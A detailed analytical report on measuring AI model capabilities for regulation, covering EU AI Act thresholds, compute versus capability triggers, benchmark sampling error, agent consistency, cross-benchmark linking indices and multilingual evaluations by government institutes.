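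The percentages are illustrative and would soon be out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose revising the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months, to remove saturated tests and raise the threshold as the leading models improve. Each new set of benchmarks needs a new formula, and someone has to test the reference model and the rest of the comparison group on those benchmarks. Otherwise a score of 1.2 in January would not be comparable with a score of 1.2 in July.

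A rising threshold can also remove a model's legal status even though the model hasn't changed, because the legal definition compares it with the most capable current models. This is harder to justify on grounds of risk, since a model that could help with a cyberattack in January can still do so in July. One could argue that the model adds little danger once stronger ones are available, but that assumes the stronger ones are as easy to obtain and no better protected.

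### Stable rankings and unstable classifications

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random noise to the scores, removing benchmarks and removing models. After each change they compared the old and new rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau value can be converted into the number of pairs that changed order.

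| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.966 | 9 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913–0.932 | 18–23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799–0.883 | 31–53 |

(The study prints two values of tau for the 10-point noise, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only 0.8182 matches a whole number of pairs, so it is probably correct.) Removing models made even less difference. Tau averaged 0.978 with a random 20 of the 33 taken out.

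The researchers conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the tests preliminary. That seems fair for ranking the whole field. But most of the 528 pairs are easy to order. For example, no plausible amount of noise would put Llama 2 above o3-mini. A model's legal status depends only on how it compares with the reference model, and tau gives that comparison no special weight.

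Mistral Large, the next model below GPT-4o, scored 0.942 against GPT-4o's 0.993. With the published weights, noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark moves a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between the two models. Mistral Large would therefore reach the 0.993 threshold about one time in three. The same noise left 98% of the pairs in order. Ordinary sampling error causes a similar problem.

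The choice of benchmarks also matters for models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and slightly lower on everything else. Under the published weights, removing any one of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval puts Mistral Large ahead. Recalculating the weights might change some of these narrow results, but a company's legal duties could still depend on whether a committee considers HumanEval saturated.

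An authority could reduce misclassification from noise by setting the threshold where few models score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.779 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 1.337. With a threshold halfway between them, 2.5-point noise would push either model across less than 5% of the time. New models will eventually score in that gap, so this works only until the next update, and models close to the threshold will need repeated tests.

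### Computation or capability as the trigger

Developers can estimate training computation before a model exists, an advantage no capability test has, so safety duties can begin during training. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls training computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. A computation figure also doesn't depend on prompts or tools, and it involves no test questions that could leak.

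Within a family of similar models, ability rises with model size. In Burden and colleagues' data, the average ability of Meta's Llama models rises from 1.61 for the smallest to 3.73 for the largest, but going from 90 billion to 405 billion parameters adds only 0.1.

Across model families, computation is a much poorer guide. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that it doesn't reflect the quality of the training data. Two models from their table show how far the triggers can diverge. The computation figures here come from the formula $6ND$ and the developers' published sizes. For DeepSeek-V3, $N$ counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token.

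| | Llama-3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training operations | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Over the $10^{25}$ line? | Yes | No |
| Capability score | 0.523 | 1.827 |
| At or above GPT-4o's score (0.993)? | No | Yes |

Llama used about ten times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 but scored lower. The computation threshold covers Llama and misses DeepSeek-V3, while a capability threshold set at GPT-4o's score would cover DeepSeek-V3 and miss Llama. A regulator who wanted to cover the most capable models would prefer the capability threshold here, if the scores are right.

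Moving the computation threshold cannot fix both errors, because a higher one would release older, inefficient models such as Llama but would also let more efficient ones through. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) included a forecast that tens of models would pass $10^{25}$ within months, which is a lot for a group of "the most advanced". *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms.

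Distillation makes computation harder to use as a threshold, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability with little computation. The Commission's guidelines address this by adding the original model's computation to that of the distilled one, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. This helps only if the original model used a lot of computation. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which was built on V3, could still be below $10^{25}$ floating-point operations even after this addition.

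The best argument for a capability trigger is that it measures what the law defines. It takes account of better data and training methods without anyone having to adjust a figure for them. But it needs a finished model, an agreed set of tests and a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. The benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal also measure general ability, so a specialised model with dangerous skills in biology could score poorly. A computation threshold could miss such a model too, which is one reason for the Commission to keep its power to designate individual models.

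The two triggers work better together than alone. Computation could determine which models need testing, and the test results could then inform the legal decision. If the threshold for testing were $10^{24}$ operations, for example, DeepSeek-V3 would have required testing, and its score would have put it in the same group as GPT-4o. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported a revised computation threshold with a rebuttal mechanism, and a provider could use test results to argue for exemption. A low score should count less toward exemption than a high score counts toward inclusion, because a low score can come from a testing mistake that a provider seeking exemption would have little reason to look for. DeepSeek-R1's low score, for example, came from a token limit.

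## Whether repeated measurements give the same result

A company whose model scores just above a legal threshold has a reason to ask for a second test. If the new score differs, the cause may be inconsistency in the test, the model or both. Better testing can reduce only the variation that comes from the test.

### A precise test of an erratic model

Reliability is a property of the metric and consistency is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. It may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, but its score on a test of 10,000 questions will nearly always be between 49% and 51%. The score is highly reliable even though the model's answers are inconsistent.

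*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on the same work. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of only 0.94. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user persona, GLM-5.1 passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the overall score. A buyer could trust that score as a summary, but would learn little from it about whether the model will finish a particular job.

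A score can be imprecise even when the model is perfectly consistent. If such a model had a true success rate of 80%, its score on a test of only 20 questions would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

### The error that comes from the choice of items

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

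In about 95% of tests, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate on items of that kind. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The formula gives too small a standard error when items come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 items provide much less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

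The same formula can be used to estimate the precision of the combined score proposed for the EU's upper threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 0.993 but report no sampling error. The table below is this report's own calculation from their published results and weights. It assumes that GPT-4o answered each item in the standard versions of the four benchmarks once.

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-4o's result | Standard error | Weight | Error in the combined score |
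|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 points | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 points | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 points | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 points | 1.98 | 0.046 |

The study doesn't state the item counts, but almost all its GPQA-diamond results match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, which fits one complete run per model.

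Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 0.13 here. A 95% interval for GPT-4o therefore runs from about 0.74 to 1.24, which includes the scores of Qwen2.5-72B (1.108), Mistral Large (0.942) and GPT-4o-mini (0.798). With GPT-4o as the reference model, Qwen2.5-72B would be classed as having high-impact capabilities and the other two would not, but the test is too imprecise to support that distinction.

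About four-fifths of the squared error comes from the 198 science questions. A different result on one of them changes the combined score by about 0.017, so the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large is equivalent to roughly three science questions. Adding thousands of general-knowledge questions would hardly reduce the error.

The wider error, which includes error from sampling the items, seems right for this purpose because the AI Act refers to capabilities, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expect to replace benchmarks as models saturate them. If a legal test simply consisted of these items, choosing them would add no sampling error, a point Wang (2025) makes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* about driving tests whose questions are public. Only variation in the model's answers would then matter.

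### Comparing models on the same items

A regulator often needs to know only whether one model is better than another. The measured difference between their scores has a smaller error if both models answer the same items, because an unusually easy set raises both scores and subtracting one from the other largely cancels the effect.

Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a second gets 76. If they answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be 6.3 points, slightly more than the difference. Now suppose they answered the same questions and were both right or both wrong on 90 of them. Of the other ten, the second model got eight right and the first got two. Because the models differ on only those ten questions, the standard error falls to 3.1 points.

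The combined scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large differ by 0.05. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.18. Comparing the models item by item would reduce it to about 0.13 if their sampling errors correlate at 0.5, but the regulator still couldn't tell which model is better. For this comparison, providers would have to supply each model's result on every item along with their percentages.

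### Other things that move a score

An agent can get a different score when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two *scaffolds* (programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run could easily be luck.

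Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model should always give the same output for the same input, but small differences in how servers round numbers and group requests can still change it. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in another, both at temperature zero.

Scores on single tasks can vary far more than total scores. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same office-software task. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9–13.2 points on average, while its total score varied by 0.6–3.9 points. The ranking changed little from one round to the next.

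Prompt wording can change scores a lot or hardly at all. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A misread instruction can affect results more on open-ended tasks.

AI graders can add much more variation than wording does. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53–70% too small because it ignored the choice of grader and wording. Adding items doesn't remove the variation from overall strictness, since a strict grader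 is strict with all of them.

Repeating a test can't reveal errors caused by faulty tasks, because an agent loses the same marks every time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.958), so the faults had little effect on comparisons between agents. But they could seriously distort a judgment about whether an agent meets a fixed threshold, since one that scores 55% might score above 60% on the repaired tasks.

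Test scores also depend on the computing resources available. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups.

Finally, the model may change while its name stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its main results because requests for it had begun going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An auditor who repeated an earlier test under the old name would have measured a different model.

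Published measurements of how much model updates change ability scores are hard to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could provide them, although the paper uses it to detect changes in a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. The method compares answers to the same questions before and after a possible change. It also compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model to see how large a difference chance can produce.

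### DeepSeek-R1 and the token limit

Elicitation can cause much larger errors than any of these. DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom of Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, with a combined score of −2.658, because it often ran out of tokens and unfinished answers scored zero. DeepSeek-V3, the model it is built on, ranked fifth with 1.827.

R1 got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among four options would get about 25%. A score that far below chance usually means something went wrong with the test. For example, R1 would have scored 7.1% if it had finished only one answer in ten and got 71% of those right.

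R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, which is well above chance and looks like an ordinary score for a mediocre model. With 12,032 items, the 95% interval would be only about 49% to 51%. This interval doesn't reveal the error caused by the token limit because it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Repeating the test with the same limit would probably give almost the same wrong score.

That result is also below the 65% minimum in the proposal's first stage, so R1 would have been dismissed before anyone saw the suspicious science score.

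Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a "mock example" and warn that there may be other such cases they haven't noticed. R1's result still shows a risk in the staged procedure, because a real provider or regulator could make the same mistake. The proposal's instructions for these benchmarks specify the style of prompt, the temperature and the number of runs, but set no token limit. They should require a limit high enough for nearly every answer to finish, and evaluators should report how many did not.

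More reasoning can also change a model's score even when the model finishes its answers. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort on groups of simple questions, counting a group as correct only if every answer in it was right. The score rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. For Gemini 4 Neon, effort made no clear difference. A score is therefore incomplete without its effort setting, and a correction worked out on one model may not suit another.

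### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators can measure consistency by giving a system the same task several times. If its chance of success on a task is $p$ and the attempts are independent, then over $k$ attempts

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

Researchers write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. A high pass@k may be enough for a programmer who can check the results and keep the best one. A hospital that lets a system act without supervision needs a high pass^k, because every attempt has to succeed.

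In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one coding agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, those last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent therefore solved some tasks dependably, failed others almost always, and had mixed results on a large group in between.

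*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) project at Princeton University, reports consistency tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, caused tool failures, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were.

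They use "reliability" for a group of properties of the agent, one of which is consistency. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. A task that an agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task it solves four times out of five counts as only 0.36.

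Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while the overall reliability score improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, but consistency did not, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused large drops for several on GAIA.

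The evidence for a general trend is limited because it covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and a single τ-bench task changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Most models already handled tool failures and changed formats well, so those parts of the overall score could not rise much.

Consistency must also rise as accuracy approaches 100%. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts must have a consistency of at least 0.81, whereas one that succeeds on 70% could have a consistency anywhere from 0.16 to 1. The lag that Rabanser and colleagues found therefore matters most on tasks that agents still often fail.

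### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google tested models for inconsistency on much easier tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Their exam has 136 families of four closely related prompts. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times without tools. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each prompt in a family four times.

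| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, at least once in 4 | Same prompt, all 4 | Family, at least once in 16 | Family, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The researchers call the difference between the last two columns the Family Reliability Gap and conclude that models rarely fail for lack of ability. That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a model always solves three prompts in a family and always fails the fourth. It would get at least one of its 16 answers right but never all 16, so it would have the largest possible gap even though its result on each prompt never varied.

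GPT-6.2 Astra seems to give consistent results when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts is only 0.4 points higher than its chance of four successes, so most of its 7.6-point family gap must come from prompts that it fails nearly every time. Across all 18 models, the researchers attribute an average of about half of the missed families to such prompts and half to answers that change between attempts. For a user, both are failures on simple questions, but repeating a question and taking the majority answer would help only with the changing answers.

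The failure rates also don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in their initial panel had failed it. Human testers got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but they didn't answer the variants or repeat any questions, so the exam can't show whether people are more consistent than models. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time.

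The grading appears fairly sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed a sample of those marked wrong and flagged an estimated 3% as possibly right. The review didn't cover answers marked right, so it can't show how many of those were wrong.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Comparing models on the same items costs nothing extra if evaluators keep the individual results. Averaging several answers to each item costs more but makes the comparison much sharper. Wang estimates the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, for two models that each solve about half:

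| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per item | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Same items compared, one answer per item | 8 points |
| Same items compared, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Averaging repeated answers has diminishing returns because it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of items. In a worked example where item difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that two answers per item cut the variance of a score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Some leaderboards already require repetition, including the one for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which requires at least five attempts per task according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). The rules should also fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them, or a provider that wanted to avoid a threshold could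 report its worst run.

Setting the temperature to zero is a simple way to try to reduce variation between runs, but it doesn't work. In Bjarnason and colleagues' own scaffold, it left DeepSWE-preview's variation unchanged and lowered its average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Messing projects that using three AI graders and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three graders, five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduce the error by only another 5%. Several graders may also share a bias, which evaluators can detect only by comparing the graders' marks with answers that people have checked.

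Repairing faulty tasks corrects scores, as the Terminal-Bench results show, but it doesn't necessarily make agents look more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents were more accurate and better calibrated on the clean set, but their consistency didn't reliably improve.

Terminal-Bench dealt with differences in computing resources by running its tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, although the update also repaired some tasks and removed others. Evaluators could choose a token limit the same way, which would probably have prevented the DeepSeek-R1 mistake. This would require a more expensive trial run, but only once for each model and benchmark.

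Because providers can update a model without notice, testers need to record the exact model version and retest regularly, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* also recommend. If the provider can't guarantee that the version stays fixed, testers could repeat a small set of items every month. This would be much cheaper than repeating the whole test, but it would detect only large changes.

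For the EU's combined score, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, three runs would reduce GPT-4o's standard error from 0.13 to about 0.10. The 95% interval would then barely exclude GPT-4o-mini but would still include Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. Using four times as many science questions would reduce the error slightly more, to about 0.08 with a single run, but experts would have to write nearly 600 new ones.

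## Whether scores can be compared across tests, languages and jurisdictions

Even a precisely measured score may not predict how a model would score on a different test, or on the same test in another country. Equal scores mean equal ability only if both tests measure the same construct, on the same scale, under the same conditions.

Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. Two 100-question tests might both have "reasoning" in their titles. If one consists of algebra and the other asks what the characters in a story want, a score of 70 on each measures a different ability. If both consist of algebra but one is harder, they measure the same ability on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the questions are identical but one laboratory allows a calculator, the testing conditions differ. Converting the scores can often correct a difference in scale, and rerunning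 a test can correct a difference in testing conditions, but neither makes scores comparable when the tests measure different abilities.

### Linking tests through shared models

Linking corrects for differences in scale between tests. Examiners often link exams by using some of the same questions in each. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on 20 shared questions but worse on the rest, the rest of this year's exam was probably harder.

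AI evaluators often have only a model's average score on each benchmark, so they link benchmarks through models that have taken both. Suppose model J scores 50% on test X and 27% on test Y, while model K has taken only test Y and scored 50%. J's scores show that Y is harder than X, by one unit if both tests have a slope of 1 in the item response formula. K did as well on Y as J did on X, so K is one unit more able than J. The formula predicts that K would score about 73% on X.

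*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used the item response formula but treated each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The 1,324 available scores covered about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, so many of the comparisons between models are indirect and rely on scores from other models and benchmarks.

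Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers co-authored it, but Epoch AI owns the index.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the ends of the range are weak evidence of its capability. The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the scale's position, which it does by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at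 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### What one point on the index means

The same change in ECI has different effects on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compares two with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
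|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For models with an ECI near 145, a one-point difference in ECI corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and nearly 5 on ARC-AGI. For models far above or below 145, it would correspond to almost no difference on either benchmark.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* also relates index scores to the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so one point would mean tasks about 15% longer. This relationship may no longer hold.

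Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The steps are equal because, under the formula, a ten-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight. That is a reasonable definition of an equal step, but it is an assumption about how scores behave, and a different curve could stretch one end of the scale.

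A bigger weakness is that the index gives each model one number. In a 2025 version of Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had an ECI of 136.2, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 136.4. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, Claude scored 22% and the distilled model scored 51%. Their nearly equal index values would have badly misled someone choosing a model for mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern across developers, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

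Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. But the two anchor models are set at 130 and 150 in every domain, even if the real gap between them is much larger in one domain than in another. The indices therefore can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

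Linking also doesn't correct for differences in testing conditions. Some of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different software around them. If a token limit cut off one model's answers, as happened to DeepSeek-R1 in the proposal for the EU's upper threshold, the formula would underestimate that model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, and that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models have done well on them.

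Even so, something like this method seems necessary for any law that replaces its benchmarks every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for the EU. Results from models tested on both the old and new benchmarks could link January's scores to July's. But the authority would have to freeze each version, because a model's ECI value can shift when other models' results are added, and a company could hardly accept a new legal duty triggered by such a shift.

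### A theory of measurement for AI

The ECI assumes that models can be ordered from less to more capable. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to check such assumptions before they assign numbers. The proposal draws on the representational theory of measurement, which treats a scale as a mapping from relations between things to relations between numbers. For example, we can give longer sticks larger numbers because if stick 1 is longer than stick 2, and stick 2 is longer than stick 3, then stick 1 is longer than stick 3.

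"More capable" may not behave like "longer". Consider three models and three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model M | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Model N | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Model L beats model M on two tests out of three, M beats model N on two, and N beats L on two. If "more capable" means winning on most tests, the ranking is circular, and no set of scores can represent it. Averaging gives all three models 70%, which hides the circularity. If "more capable" means winning on every test, none of the models is more capable than another.

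Different tests often rank real models in a similar order, as the studies of a general factor found, so one scale may be a tolerable summary. Under a measurement theory, whoever publishes that scale would have to show that the order holds for the models and tests concerned, and state which arithmetic the scale allows. Perrier classifies a leaderboard as an ordinal scale and a hypothetical score from item response theory as an interval scale.

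The proposal also draws on *metrology*, the science of measurement standards. A grocer's scale can be trusted partly because someone has checked it against a reference weight. AI laboratories have no equivalent, but an open-weight model could come close. Before testing anything new, any laboratory could download the same model file, run it on an agreed test and check whether the model gets the expected score. This would reveal faults in the laboratory's set-up, but it would not show whether the test measures the right ability.

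Perrier's paper is an outline with no measurements. Most of the psychometric tools Perrier recommends already exist, and Perrier lists obstacles that no theory will remove, such as models that change during use and companies that show outsiders only their models' outputs. The paper's most useful demand is the modest one that every published score come with a statement of what it ranks and how far the numbers can be trusted as quantities.

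### When a test changes language

Measurement invariance, discussed earlier for people and machines, also has to hold between the language versions of a test. Otherwise, a score on an arithmetic test in Korean partly measures proficiency in Korean.

A single badly translated item is fairly easy to find. If models do equally well in both languages on 49 questions and much worse in Korean on the fiftieth, the wording of the fiftieth is probably at fault. A translation that makes every item harder by the same amount $c$ leaves no such trace, because

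$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-(b+c))}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-((\theta-c)-b)}}$$

The predicted answers are exactly the same whether the test is harder or the model is less able. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators need outside evidence, such as the results of bilingual people who take both language versions.

Writing new questions in each language avoids awkward translations and foreign content, but leaves the two tests with no items in common. Running the same models on both tests can't link the scores either, because the evaluator is trying to find out whether a model is equally able in both languages. A sensible compromise is to report two scores, one on a translated core that allows rough comparison between languages and one on local questions. The local score matters a good deal to users. In the study of everyday culture mentioned earlier, models did far better on questions about the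 United States than on questions about Ethiopia.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of government institutes met many of these problems. They translated over 6,000 prompts to test whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, respond safely to harmful requests in ten languages. This is a test of propensity, but a test of ability would face the same difficulties. One prompt was meant to involve a copyright violation with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there and the right answer was different, even if the translation was perfect.

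On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in the other languages were generally a little worse than in English, within about 10 to 15%. But on privacy, English was below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

The choice of grader could easily have distorted these comparisons. The researchers also had a language model grade the responses, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. A 10-point gap between two languages could therefore come entirely from a grader that is less accurate in one of them. The human verdicts seem more trustworthy, because when English and non-English responses received different verdicts, their content did differ in over 80% of cases.

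Tests of agents are harder to translate because their tools need translating too. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the corresponding tool, which could make the tool fail. When an agent fails a task for this reason, the result does not measure its ability in that language.

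The same study tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, checking whether they avoided fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The better model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. With 156 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 points between the best and worst of nine languages. The observed gap was twice that. Language probably mattered, but uneven translation quality may have too, and the study doesn't separate the two.

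### One model in three laboratories

Both studies came from a network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run three joint exercises:

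| Exercise | Main participants | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a test in 14 languages |
| Second, 2025 | All members except the US | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safe responses in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| Third, 2025 | All members except the US | Two unnamed models as agents; two open models for cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks |

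The US also contributed analysis to the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The pilot is the clearest test of whether institutes get the same result, because three of them ran the same model on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

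| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences in their results to token limits and to the programs that extracted the final answer from the model's text. In Singapore's first run, the model appeared to get about 10% of the questions wrong, but the true figure was nearer 4%.

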